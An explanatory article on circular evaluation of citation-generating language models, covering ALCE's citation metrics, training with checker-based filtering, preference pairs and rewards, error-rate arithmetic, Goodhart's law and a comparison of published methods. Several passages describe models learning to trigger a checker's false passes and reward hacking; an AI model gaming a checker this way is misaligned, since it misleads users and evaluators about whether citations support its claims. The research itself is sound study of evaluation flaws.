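# Circular evaluation when one attribution checker both trains and scores a model

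## How citation checkers score answers and train models

Language models often cite sources when they answer factual questions, so that readers can check the answers. Measuring how well a model cites requires thousands of judgments about whether a given source supports a given sentence. Human judgments are slow and expensive, so most research groups use an attribution checker, a model that assesses whether a cited passage supports a statement. Researchers also use these assessments in training, to choose examples or to reward a model for good citations. Using one checker for both training and scoring is called circular evaluation, and it makes the score hard to interpret because the model has already been trained to do well on that checker.

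### Answers with citations

The usual setting is long-form question answering. A user asks a question that takes a paragraph to answer, a search program fetches a few short passages from a large collection, and a language model writes an answer from them. Bracketed numbers after each sentence cite the passages it is based on. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard benchmark for this setting, ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation). ALCE divides its collections into 100-word passages, which people can verify more easily than whole web pages. Each sentence of an answer counts as one statement and may cite up to three passages.

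The field takes its definition of when a passage supports a statement from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement *s* is attributable to an identified source *P* if an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". In the paper's example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his album "Wonderwall Music" as November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out is attributable to that paragraph, although the paragraph never mentions his age, because the hearer can calculate it from the two dates. If a system writes only "he was 25 years old", the hearer first works out from the conversation who "he" is and which moment the sentence refers to.

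A sentence is attributable if its source supports it, even if both are wrong. A true sentence that cites an irrelevant source is not attributable. Rashkin and colleagues left source quality to other measures.

In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) had human raters apply the definition. Several raters judged whether they could interpret an answer and whether the source fully supported it, and the majority judgment was used. Bohnet and colleagues also ran AutoAIS, which replaces the raters with an automatic classifier. They kept the human ratings as the gold standard and judged the automatic score suitable for use during development.

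### NLI models and LLM judges

AutoAIS uses a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which decides whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. An NLI model can check a citation by taking the cited passage as the premise and the statement that cites it as the hypothesis.

*TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) gave this approach much of its credibility. It compared 12 automatic metrics on 11 datasets in which people had marked texts as consistent or inconsistent with a source. An NLI model built on the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 language model averaged 81.5 on a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation of consistent from inconsistent texts. Simple word overlap averaged 63.8. ALCE uses a checker named after the study, also an 11-billion-parameter T5, which was fine-tuned on six datasets of entailment, fact verification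 and paraphrase. The checker receives the premise and the hypothesis as one string and outputs "1" if the premise entails the hypothesis.

The study also found that the best metrics did worse when the source text was longer than 200 tokens (roughly, words). A statement that cites three ALCE passages gives the checker about 300 words to read. The metrics also missed small errors. In one example, the source explained that "philately" is the English version of a French word, but the generated text called it a French word. All three of the best metrics misclassified that text. These weaknesses probably carry over to the NLI model in ALCE, but the study did not measure them there, and the NLI model it tested had different training data.

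NLI-style checking still dominates the evaluation of attribution, according to the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025). More recent work often replaces the NLI model with a prompted LLM judge, a general-purpose language model that takes the statement, the source and written instructions and returns a rating. *CiteEval* (2025) describes one such metric, LQAC, which adds a grade for partial support to AutoAIS and uses GPT-4o for the inference.

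When a judge works from a prompt, the prompt's wording determines what counts as support. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the judge rates statements as "fully supported", "partially supported" or "no support". The top rating applies to statements for which the snippet supports "most information". Rashkin and colleagues' test is stricter, because a hearer would not affirm "According to *P*, *s*" if the source *P* lacked one detail of the statement *s*.

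In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) split the judgement of a citation into two questions, whether the source is relevant and whether it supports the claim. In their example, a calculus textbook is cited for the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms. The textbook covers Taylor series, so it is relevant, but it defines them as infinite sums, so it does not support the claim. A judge that does not separate the two questions will pass citations like this one. Leung, Lumer and colleagues also compared eight current judges and found that models with similar overall accuracy could have opposite biases, some towards accepting bad citations and others towards rejecting good ones.

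### Citation recall and citation precision

ALCE turns a checker's verdicts into two scores. Write φ(premise, hypothesis) for the checker's output, 1 for entailment and 0 otherwise, and let $C_i$ be the set of passages that statement $s_i$ cites. The recall of a statement is

$$
\text{recall}(s_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C_i \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \phi(\text{concat}(C_i),\, s_i) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}
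$$

where concat joins the cited passages end to end. Citation recall is the average over all statements in the answer. It is the share of statements that their cited passages, taken together, support.

Citation precision looks at each citation separately. A citation $c$ in $C_i$ is irrelevant if

$$
\phi(c,\, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\text{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c\}),\, s_i) = 1,
$$

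that is, if it cannot support the statement alone and the other citations manage without it. A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Put the other way round, within a supported statement a citation counts if it supports the statement alone or if removing it breaks the support. The average over all citations is the answer's citation precision.

An invented example shows the rules at work. Suppose the search program returns four passages about a lighthouse:

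- A: The engineer Ada Lorne designed Harrow lighthouse, which first shone in 1871.
- B: Harrow lighthouse stands 31 metres tall on the north shore of the bay.
- C: The last keeper left Harrow lighthouse in 1968.
- D: The coastguard switched off Harrow lighthouse in 1995, after a storm wrecked the lamp.

The model writes three sentences, and a careful reader plays the part of φ.

| Statement | Cites | Recall | Precision of each citation |
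|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lorne designed Harrow lighthouse, which first shone in 1871. | A, B | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| Harrow lighthouse lost its last keeper in 1968 and its light in 1995. | C, D | 1 | C: 1, D: 1 |
| The coastguard closed Harrow lighthouse because ships had satellite navigation. | D | 0 | D: 0 |

Passage A supports the first sentence by itself, so B is irrelevant. Neither C nor D fully supports the second sentence by itself, but together they do, so both count. The third sentence is unsupported because its cited passage is on the right subject but gives a different reason for the closure. Two of the three sentences are supported, for a citation recall of 67%, and three of the five citations count, for a precision of 60%.

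These figures depend on the checker as much as on the answer. If φ wrongly passed the third sentence, recall would rise to 100% and precision to 80% without any change to the answer.

The precision rule is known to miss partial support. Suppose passage B had said that the lighthouse first shone in 1871. B would then confirm half of the first sentence, which many readers would welcome, but it would still score 0 because A supports the whole sentence. Gao and colleagues' human annotators gave credit for this kind of partial support. TRUE cannot detect it, so ALCE's precision can be lower than the annotators' precision.

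### Three datasets and their measures of correctness

ALCE takes 1,000 questions from each of three existing datasets. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions, such as when the United States broke away from England, whose answers must cover several readings. Correctness is the share of the listed short answers that appear word for word in the output. QAMPARI asks for lists, such as the films in which Gong Li appeared. ALCE measures the precision and recall of the listed items, and gives full recall to any answer with at least five correct items. ELI5 collects how, why and what questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". A language model extracts three claims from a reference answer, and correctness is the share of those claims that the output entails.

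On ELI5, the TRUE checker produces the correctness score as well as both citation scores, so a high correctness score is not an independent check on the citation scores.

Correctness has to be measured separately because citation scores alone are easy to game. Gao and colleagues tested an answer that copied the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result. On ASQA, it scored 98.7% for both citation recall and precision, while ChatGPT scored 73.6% for recall and 63.0% for precision. But the copied text contained only 18.9% of the correct short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT.

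### From score to training signal

ALCE came without training data because none of its three datasets contains example answers with citations, and paying people to write them is expensive. This shortage largely explains why researchers began using checkers in training. According to Leung and colleagues, WebGPT, an early OpenAI system, learned from human preferences between cited answers, while DeepMind's GopherCite got its reward from a model built to check whether citations support an answer. A ready-made checker saves researchers the expense of collecting preferences or building such a model. It can be used in training in four main ways.

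The simplest way to train a model with a citation checker is filtering. Researchers generate many cited answers, score them all, discard those below a threshold and fine-tune a model on the rest. Honovich and colleagues had already proposed using consistency metrics to clean training data. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) filtered one of the datasets for a research agent, keeping only long answers that scored above 0.6 on both citation precision and coverage of the required content. Every answer above the threshold counts the same, whether it barely passed or had perfect citations.

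Rejection sampling is more selective. The model under training writes several answers to the same question, the checker scores them, and the researchers keep the best one as a training example. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to individual sentences as well as whole answers. At each step, the researchers score candidate continuations and extend only the highest-scoring ones. With more candidates, the checker has more chances to find a well-supported answer, but also more chances to find one that it overrates.

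Both methods teach only from good examples. A preference pair adds a bad one: two answers to the same question, with a label saying which is better. The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed for human labels. In citation training, the answer with the higher checker score can take the place of the one people preferred. For a question $x$ with better answer $y_w$ and worse answer $y_l$, the loss is

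$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\, \log \sigma\big( \beta\, [\, h(y_w) - h(y_l) \,] \big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).
$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss ties the model to its starting point. The term $h(y)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer, and the expectation averages over all pairs. Before training, the two models agree, so $h$ is zero for both answers and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, then with β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63. Rafailov and colleagues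 show that each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

The checker affects the loss only by deciding which answer is labelled $y_w$. If it gets a pair backwards, the loss treats the label as correct and pushes the model towards the worse-supported answer.

Reinforcement learning keeps the checker in the loop. The model writes an answer, receives a reward $r(x, y)$, and shifts towards answers that earn more. The standard objective, as Rafailov and colleagues give it, is

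$$
\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big( r(x,y) \big) - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big( \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big).
$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the model's answers become less like those of the starting model. It is partly a safeguard, because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and the penalty discourages answers unlike that data.

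Huang and colleagues built their reward directly from ALCE's measures. The reward adds 0.2 for each sentence that TRUE classifies as supported by its citations and subtracts 0.2 for each sentence that it doesn't. It also adds or subtracts 0.2 per citation for precision, and includes a term for correctness. Under ALCE's rules, the lighthouse answer would get 0.4 for its citations. If the checker wrongly classified the third sentence as supported, that single error would triple the citation reward to 1.2, and training would lead the model to write more sentences of that sort.

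Shao and colleagues used an LLM judge that gives each claim 1, 0.5 or 0 for support and 1 or 0 for the relevance of the cited text. The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a claim with relevant evidence but only partial support still gets two thirds of the full mark. The average over claims makes up 60% of the citation reward, and the other 40% depends on whether the citations point to snippets that exist. *DEEPRUBRIC* combines its two components in the same proportions.

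### Circular evaluation

The easiest checker to use for evaluation is the one already used in training. Huang and colleagues, for example, report their results with ALCE's metrics, so they used TRUE both to reward citations during training and to score the trained model's citations.

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, describe the general problem in search engine research as circularity, in which an automatic evaluator's output influences a system's design or training and the evaluation then risks reinforcing itself. Their example is BM25, a classic keyword-ranking formula. If researchers declared BM25's top ten results to be the relevant documents, BM25 would get a perfect score for its top ten, and nobody would learn anything about how well it searches.

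A citation evaluation is circular when it uses a shared checker, which both provides the training signal and scores the trained model. A held-out checker is not used to train the model it scores. The BM25 case is extreme because the system and the standard are identical. A citation checker is usually a fair but imperfect guide to human readers' judgments, so a model trained on its verdicts may well have learned to cite better. Some of the rise in the model's score may also come from answers that benefit from the checker's particular mistakes.

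The measured gain is the rise in a checker's score during training, while the real gain is the rise in the share of statements that careful human readers find supported by their citations. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a related field, comparing the training judge's reward with a reference reward that requires three frontier models from different families to agree. The paper treats even that panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth.

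A checker's score can rise more than human ratings do, even before any training takes place. When Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers per question and kept the one with the best automatic citation recall, that score rose by 8.6 points on ASQA and 10.2 on ELI5, while human annotators measured rises of 4.6 and 8.9. Training applies the same kind of selection over thousands of examples and builds the result into the model. If a paper then reports a higher score from the same checker, it is unclear how much of the gain is real.

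## When a shared checker overstates a gain and when it understates one

A checker that makes mistakes at the same rates before and after the model is trained understates a real improvement. It can overstate one only if its error rates change, which training the model on its verdicts can cause. Both results follow from simple arithmetic on how often the checker passes supported and unsupported statements.

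### The measured score

Let $p$ be the share of statements in a model's answers that careful readers would find supported by their citations. The checker passes a supported statement with probability $s$, its hit rate, and an unsupported one with probability $f$, its false-pass rate. On average, its score for the model is

$$
m = s\,p + f\,(1-p).
$$

The first term counts the supported statements that pass, and the second counts the unsupported ones that wrongly pass. Citation recall follows this formula directly because it is an average of the checker's verdicts. Citation precision follows it less directly because ALCE runs the checker on several subsets of a statement's citations, and a false pass on one subset can make a necessary citation look redundant.

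*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the estimator built on this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who in 1978 wanted to work out how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to show that a judge's score is too high when $p$ is below $f/(f+1-s)$ and too low when $p$ is above it. For a checker with a hit rate $s$ of 0.9 and a false-pass rate $f$ of 0.2, the threshold is two thirds, so weaker models below it score too high and stronger models above it score too low.

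*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that a judge's score can exceed the true score by at most the share of answers that are wrong. For citations, that share is $1-p$, where $p$ is the share of statements that readers would accept as supported. If readers would accept 90% of a model's statements, no checker can overstate the model's support by more than 10 points, whatever happened in training. If they would accept only 50%, the limit is 50 points.

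These results concern the score at one point in time. Scores that are too high both before and after training can still understate the gain.

### What a measured gain consists of

Write 0 for values before training and 1 for values after it, and Δ for the change. Subtracting one score from the other and rearranging gives

$$
m_1 - m_0 = (s_0 - f_0)\,\Delta p \;+\; p_1\,\Delta s \;+\; (1-p_1)\,\Delta f.
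$$

The first term is the real gain, $\Delta p$, multiplied by Youden's index, which is the checker's hit rate minus its false-pass rate. In the example, the index is 0.7. When a statement goes from unsupported to supported, its chance of passing rises only from 20% to 90%, so ten points of real improvement add seven points to the score.

The term $p_1\,\Delta s$ comes from a change in the hit rate. A model might learn to split long sentences or stay close to the wording of its sources, and the checker might then pass supported statements that it used to reject. Readers would have accepted the earlier versions too, so support has not improved. The hit rate can also fall if training teaches a model to combine facts from several passages and the checker handles such combinations badly. The score then understates the improvement in support.

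The last term, $(1-p_1)\,\Delta f$, comes from a change in the false-pass rate. It is positive when the unsupported statements that remain after training are the kind the checker tends to miss.

The table below gives four outcomes for a model that starts with 50% true support. The checker's hit rate starts at 0.9 and its false-pass rate at 0.2, so the model's score before training is 0.55.

| After training | True support | Hit rate | False-pass rate | Score | Measured gain | Real gain |
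|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support rises, error rates hold | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 7 points | 10 points |
| Support rises, hit rate falls | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 1 point | 10 points |
| Support and false passes both rise | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 19 points | 10 points |
| Only false passes rise | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 15 points | 0 points |

With steady error rates, the checker measures seven of the ten points. If the false-pass rate rises to 0.5, the four in ten statements that are still unsupported add another 12 points, making the measured gain nearly double the real one. In the last row, the model has not improved, but a paper would still report a 15-point rise in citation recall.

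A small rise in the false-pass rate can turn an understated gain into an overstated one. When the real gain is ten points, the steady checker understates it by three. Raising the false-pass rate from 0.20 to 0.275 makes up those three points, and any further rise overstates the gain. Changes in the hit rate can inflate the score much less. At 60% true support, raising the hit rate from 0.9 to 1 would add six points, while raising the false-pass rate from 0.2 to 1 would add 32.

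A judge's errors can outweigh a real difference between two models even when neither was trained on its verdicts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, applies the same formula to such comparisons. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen. The judge had a Youden index of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, where it was close to guessing. A checker's error rates may also differ between a model before training and the same model after training. With a shared checker there is a specific reason to expect a difference, because its verdicts shaped the trained model.

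### How selection teaches the checker's mistakes

Suppose researchers take 100 statements from the starting model, 50 supported and 50 unsupported, and keep those that the checker passes. It passes 45 of the supported statements and 10 of the unsupported ones. Of the 55 they keep, 82% are supported and 18% are the checker's mistakes.

This is a much better training set than the unfiltered one, and a model that learns from it should cite better. But the ten unsupported statements are the errors that this checker misses, not a random sample of the model's errors. Nothing in the training data distinguishes them from the other 45, so fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate both.

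The share of passing statements that are unsupported depends heavily on the starting model. If only 20% of the model's statements had support, 47% of those that passed would be unsupported, compared with 5% if 80% had support. Drawing more answers makes this worse on questions where the model never finds good evidence. If all its drafts are unsupported and the checker's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 20% for one draft, 59% for four and 97% for sixteen. Rejection sampling then adds an unsupported draft that passed to the training set as the best answer available.

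Whether these mistakes inflate the later score depends on whether the checker repeats them on similar statements. Suppose a model learns to reproduce the filtered mix exactly, so that 82% of its new statements have support, a real gain of 32 points. If the checker's errors are random and independent for each statement, it still passes 20% of the new unsupported statements. The score rises to 77%, and the measured gain of 22 points understates the real one. Now suppose the checker starts with the same error rates, but its errors depend on the kind of statement, and the model reproduces exactly the kinds that passed. Everything the model writes then passes, so the score is 100% and the measured gain of 45 points overstates the real one.

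Real checkers probably lie between these extremes. A checker that misses one invented reason, like the one for the lighthouse's closure, may well miss others. If it does, invented reasons will be over-represented among the unsupported statements in the training set, and the model may learn to give reasons even when the source doesn't.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, found the same divide in a survey of 58 studies, mostly on training with automatic rewards for mathematics and code. Random errors mostly slowed learning. The serious damage came from false passes that a model could learn to trigger, sometimes even when they were rare at first. The survey also includes evidence that the false-pass rate depends on which model wrote the answers. One judge that worked without reference answers passed 32% of a weaker model's wrong answers and 83% of a stronger model's.

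The 82% figure also depends on the checker being able to tell good answers from bad ones to the same question. A checker can agree well with people overall and still do this poorly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a judge picked the best of four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts generally drew good responses. The judge's choices achieved only 21% of the improvement possible with perfect selection. A citation checker with the same weakness would produce a smaller real gain than its overall error rates suggest.

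### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law

The optimizer's curse is a milder version of this problem. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their illustration, which the EA Forum quotes, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is overestimated by 0.85 on average.

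Because of the winner's curse, the answers selected for training will have checker scores that are too high on average. If the checker's errors are random, this inflation disappears when the trained model writes new answers. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this kind of inflation in models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored best on a small set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

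When the particular sample of questions inflates a measured gain, fresh questions expose the inflation and larger question sets reduce it. A citation checker's repeatable mistakes recur with every new set of questions because they come from the checker itself, so a larger set only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

The broader principle is Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, as the optimizer's curse describes. The 18% of false passes in the training set are an example. This effect occurs with any imperfect checker, however careful the researchers are.

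In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes cases into a region where the measure no longer tracks the goal. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure. The equivalent problem arises with a citation checker when researchers measure its error rates on ordinary answers and then apply those rates to the unusual answers of a heavily trained model.

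Causal Goodhart arises when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and the model it trains then writes longer answers that are no better. In citation training, the misleading feature might be shared wording. Sentences that reuse a passage's words are probably supported more often than others, but a model can reuse the words and still misstate what the passage says.

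In adversarial Goodhart, an agent manipulates the measure for its own ends. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models in its 2022 experiments as too weak to do this. But the false-pass rate can rise without any such intent, because training makes a model more likely to write whatever passes the checker.

Optimizing against a flawed measure can be merely disappointing or it can do harm. In a simple model where the measure equals the goal plus an error, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. With normally distributed errors, Goodhart's law is weak, meaning that optimization is merely disappointing. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, then among the top-scoring options, higher scores go with worse results. For citations, the harmful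 case arises when unsupported statements that pass the checker are easier to write than supported ones. If true support fell from 50% to 40% while the false-pass rate rose to 0.8, the checker's score would rise from 0.55 to 0.84.

### The case that sharing is harmless

A defender of shared checkers can compare them to software tests. Programmers write code until it passes its tests and then report that it passes, which isn't circular because the tests define what the code is supposed to do. Similarly, the checker defines what counts as support for a citation, training teaches the model to meet that standard, and the score measures how well it does. On this view, evaluating with another checker would only introduce different errors, and if the original checker's error rates stay the same, its score understates the gain.

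*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives theoretical support for training on an imperfect checker. It models reinforcement learning with a reward that is sometimes wrong. As long as the hit rate is higher than the false-pass rate, errors mainly affect how fast the model learns, not whether it gets better or worse. A checker with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-pass rate of 0.2 easily meets that condition. However, the analysis treats errors as random noise, so it does not cover errors that the model can learn to trigger.

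The argument protects the *score* only if one of two conditions holds. The first is that the checker's verdict is itself the goal. A paper could define success as entailment according to TRUE, which would make the measured gain real by definition. But readers still wouldn't know whether they could rely on the citations, and Rashkin and colleagues defined attribution by what an ordinary hearer would affirm. The second condition is that the checker's error rates stay about the same on the trained model's answers, so low error rates on the starting model's answers are not enough.

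Even test suites do not fully meet this standard. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a small coding model on 250 short Python exercises. One version earned rewards for programs that passed the exercise's original tests, about three per exercise. The other earned them for programs that passed a separate set of about 100 tests. Everything else was the same, and Zhang used the larger test sets to score both versions on new exercises.

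The model trained on the weak tests and the other version both improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new exercises from the same collection. Across all the held-out exercises, the model trained on the weak tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the other. Its reward during training was 8.37 points higher, but it had no matching advantage in ability. Zhang examined the programs that had passed the weak tests and failed the larger set, and found that 48% were truly wrong. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as faults in the larger test set.

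The share of false passes stayed level from the first training steps, and the untrained model wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. Training on the weak tests seems to have kept existing errors without teaching new ones. Such errors would inflate the scores both before and after training, so most of the inflation would cancel out of a measured gain. This is good evidence for those who defend sharing a checker, although it comes from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and fairly short training runs.

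Evidence from test suites may not carry over to citation checkers. A test suite runs the program and misses errors only on inputs it doesn't try, whereas a citation checker reads text, and its mistakes can depend on phrasing, which a language model controls directly. In one controlled study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a reward that wrongly favoured the word "python" cut accuracy on arithmetic problems from 85.6% to 0.6%. A citation checker may have no comparable trigger, but a low initial error rate would not rule one out.

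When a checker defines the goal, its errors become part of the goal. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) tested judges that first answer the question themselves and accept only a matching answer. Answering first makes a judge harder to persuade, but when the judge's own answer was wrong, optimization reproduced the mistake while the scores stayed excellent.

### Whether training helps and whether the score can show by how much

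Much of the disagreement about shared checkers comes from failing to separate whether training on a checker helps from whether its score shows how much. Training can help if the checker favours supported statements over unsupported ones when choosing among answers to the same question. The score can show the size of the improvement only if the checker's error rates have not changed, or if someone has measured how they changed. A checker can easily meet the first condition but not the second. In the third row of the table, the real improvement was ten points, but the checker's score rose by 19.

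Dietz and colleagues found this split in search engine research. They used an LLM judge called Umbrela to reorder the search results of systems entered in a 2024 competition. The reordering improved the results according to human assessors, so the judge was useful as part of the system. When Umbrela was also used to score the reordered results, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1. The same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on the human assessments.

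Solving the formula for true support gives $p = (m-f)/(s-f)$, but the error rates have to come from human labels on the trained model's own answers. With the rates from before training, the third row's score of 0.74 gives an estimate of 77% support, which is further from the true 60% than the raw score is.

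## Which checker trained and which scored in published work

When people haven't labeled a trained model's answers, the best guide to how far to trust a reported gain is which checker trained the model and which scored it. Of seven methods published between 2023 and 2025, three used TRUE for both training and scoring, and a fourth very probably did. A fifth used the same citation measures to choose training data and to score the result. The other two trained with a different checker and used TRUE only for scoring.

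### What the checker does during training

In AGREE, the checker, TRUE, chooses the citations. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation*, had a language model write four uncited answers to each question from five retrieved passages. TRUE then scored every passage against every sentence, and the researchers cited the highest-scoring passage for each sentence if its score exceeded 0.7. The answer with the best average support became the training example. TRUE had therefore approved every citation the model learned from. If TRUE wrongly accepted the invented reason for the lighthouse's closure, AGREE would cite passage D for it and train the model to do the same.

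The model also learned to list the sentences for which TRUE had found no support, and at test time it could search for more evidence on them. With Google's text-bison as the base model, citation recall on ASQA, as scored by TRUE, was 47.3% with prompting, 65.9% after training and 73.2% with the extra searches. Ye and colleagues note that citation recall is essentially the score they used to select the training answers.

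*A3* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses its checker, TRUE, for a simpler task, filtering answers. The researchers asked GPT-4 to write questions and cited answers from Wikipedia passages, then kept only answers with a citation F1 of at least 0.9 according to TRUE, where F1 is the harmonic mean of citation recall and precision. This left 13,225 of 31,823 answers. A second collection, based on scientific papers, shrank from 19,924 answers to 1,275. To make preference pairs, the researchers made worse versions of the remaining answers by adding, removing or swapping citations at random, or had a model answer from irrelevant passages. They used TRUE to select the better answer in each pair, but not the worse one.

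Training on the Wikipedia data raised the ASQA recall of Llama 3.1 8B from 2.4% to 82.7%. Wang and colleagues compare their results with the 73.6% recall that Gao and colleagues obtained for GPT-3.5 using TRUE, so TRUE was very probably the scorer here too.

Trust-Align uses citation scores to find bad answers. In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write the preferred answers by joining known correct claims to their citations. For the rejected answers, they ran a fine-tuned Llama 2 model on about 70,000 sets of questions and documents. About 40,000 of its answers contained errors, and the researchers kept the worst half of these. Low citation recall and low citation precision each counted against an answer, and the same two measures form the citation part of the final score.

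In this role, the checker causes harm by rejecting supported statements. Training on those verdicts could steer a model away from well-supported sentences that the checker wrongly rejects. The score would then rise because the checker's hit rate (the share of supported statements it passes) rises. This can inflate the score less than a rise in its false-pass rate (the share of unsupported statements it passes) can.

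APO and FRONT did not use TRUE in training. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) present APO in *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning*. They used Self-RAG, an earlier model trained to critique retrieved passages and its own answers, to label whether each cited passage was relevant and whether it supported the statement. Using these labels, they generated good statements and deliberately faulty ones, for example by telling the model to fabricate a fact, and produced 95,263 preference pairs.

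In *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) built their own checker for FRONT by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 8,834 human judgments of citations from real AI search engines. The checker gave each statement 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, and the researchers discarded answers that averaged below 0.8. For the later preference pairs, they simply treated ChatGPT's answers as better than a smaller model's.

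Several of the same researchers later returned to TRUE for START, which improves a model by training it on its own answers. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving*, used TRUE both to select those answers and to score the trained model. The table compares START with the other methods, including the fine-grained rewards of Huang and colleagues. All gains are measured on ASQA.

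| Method | Training signal | Checker in training | Checker in scoring | Headline gain | Other checks on citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGREE | Best of four answers, with citations chosen by the checker | TRUE | TRUE | Recall from 47.3 to 73.2 | None |
| Fine-grained rewards | Rejection sampling, then reinforcement learning | TRUE, then the smaller AttrScore | TRUE | Recall from 74.8 to 77.8 | Researchers classified errors in 30 answers |
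| START | Rejection sampling and preference pairs | TRUE | TRUE | F1 from 23.5 to 80.0 | People rated 30 answers from each of five systems |
| A3 | Filtering, then preference pairs | TRUE | Very probably TRUE | Recall from 2.4 to 82.7 | Not confirmed |
| Trust-Align | Preference pairs with the worst answers as negatives | An NLI model with ALCE's formulas | The same measures | F1 up 26.75% on baselines | Not confirmed |
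| APO | Preference pairs | Self-RAG 7B | TRUE | F1 from 63.5 to 71.2 | People reviewed 50 answers that TRUE had faulted |
| FRONT | Filtering, then preference pairs | Llama 2 7B trained on human labels | TRUE | F1 from 17.6 to 73.6 | People rated quotations, not citations |

The size of a reported gain depends heavily on the starting point. APO's 7.7-point gain is over a model that had already trained on cited answers, while FRONT's 56-point gain is over a base model given only a few examples in its prompt. Such base models often don't cite at all. Huang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B added citations to only a very small share of its sentences, even after seeing examples. A sentence without a citation fails under any checker, so much of the rise from a very low start probably reflects a real change in behaviour.

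The last column also needs careful reading, because Li and colleagues reviewed only answers in which TRUE had found an error. Their review can show which kinds of errors TRUE catches, but it cannot measure how many unsupported statements TRUE passes.

### Fine-grained rewards: the reward is the metric

The overlap is easiest to see in the fine-grained rewards, which add or subtract 0.2 for each sentence based on the same TRUE verdict that ALCE's citation recall counts as 1 or 0. In their appendix, Huang and colleagues explain citation recall as the share of sentences that receive the positive reward.

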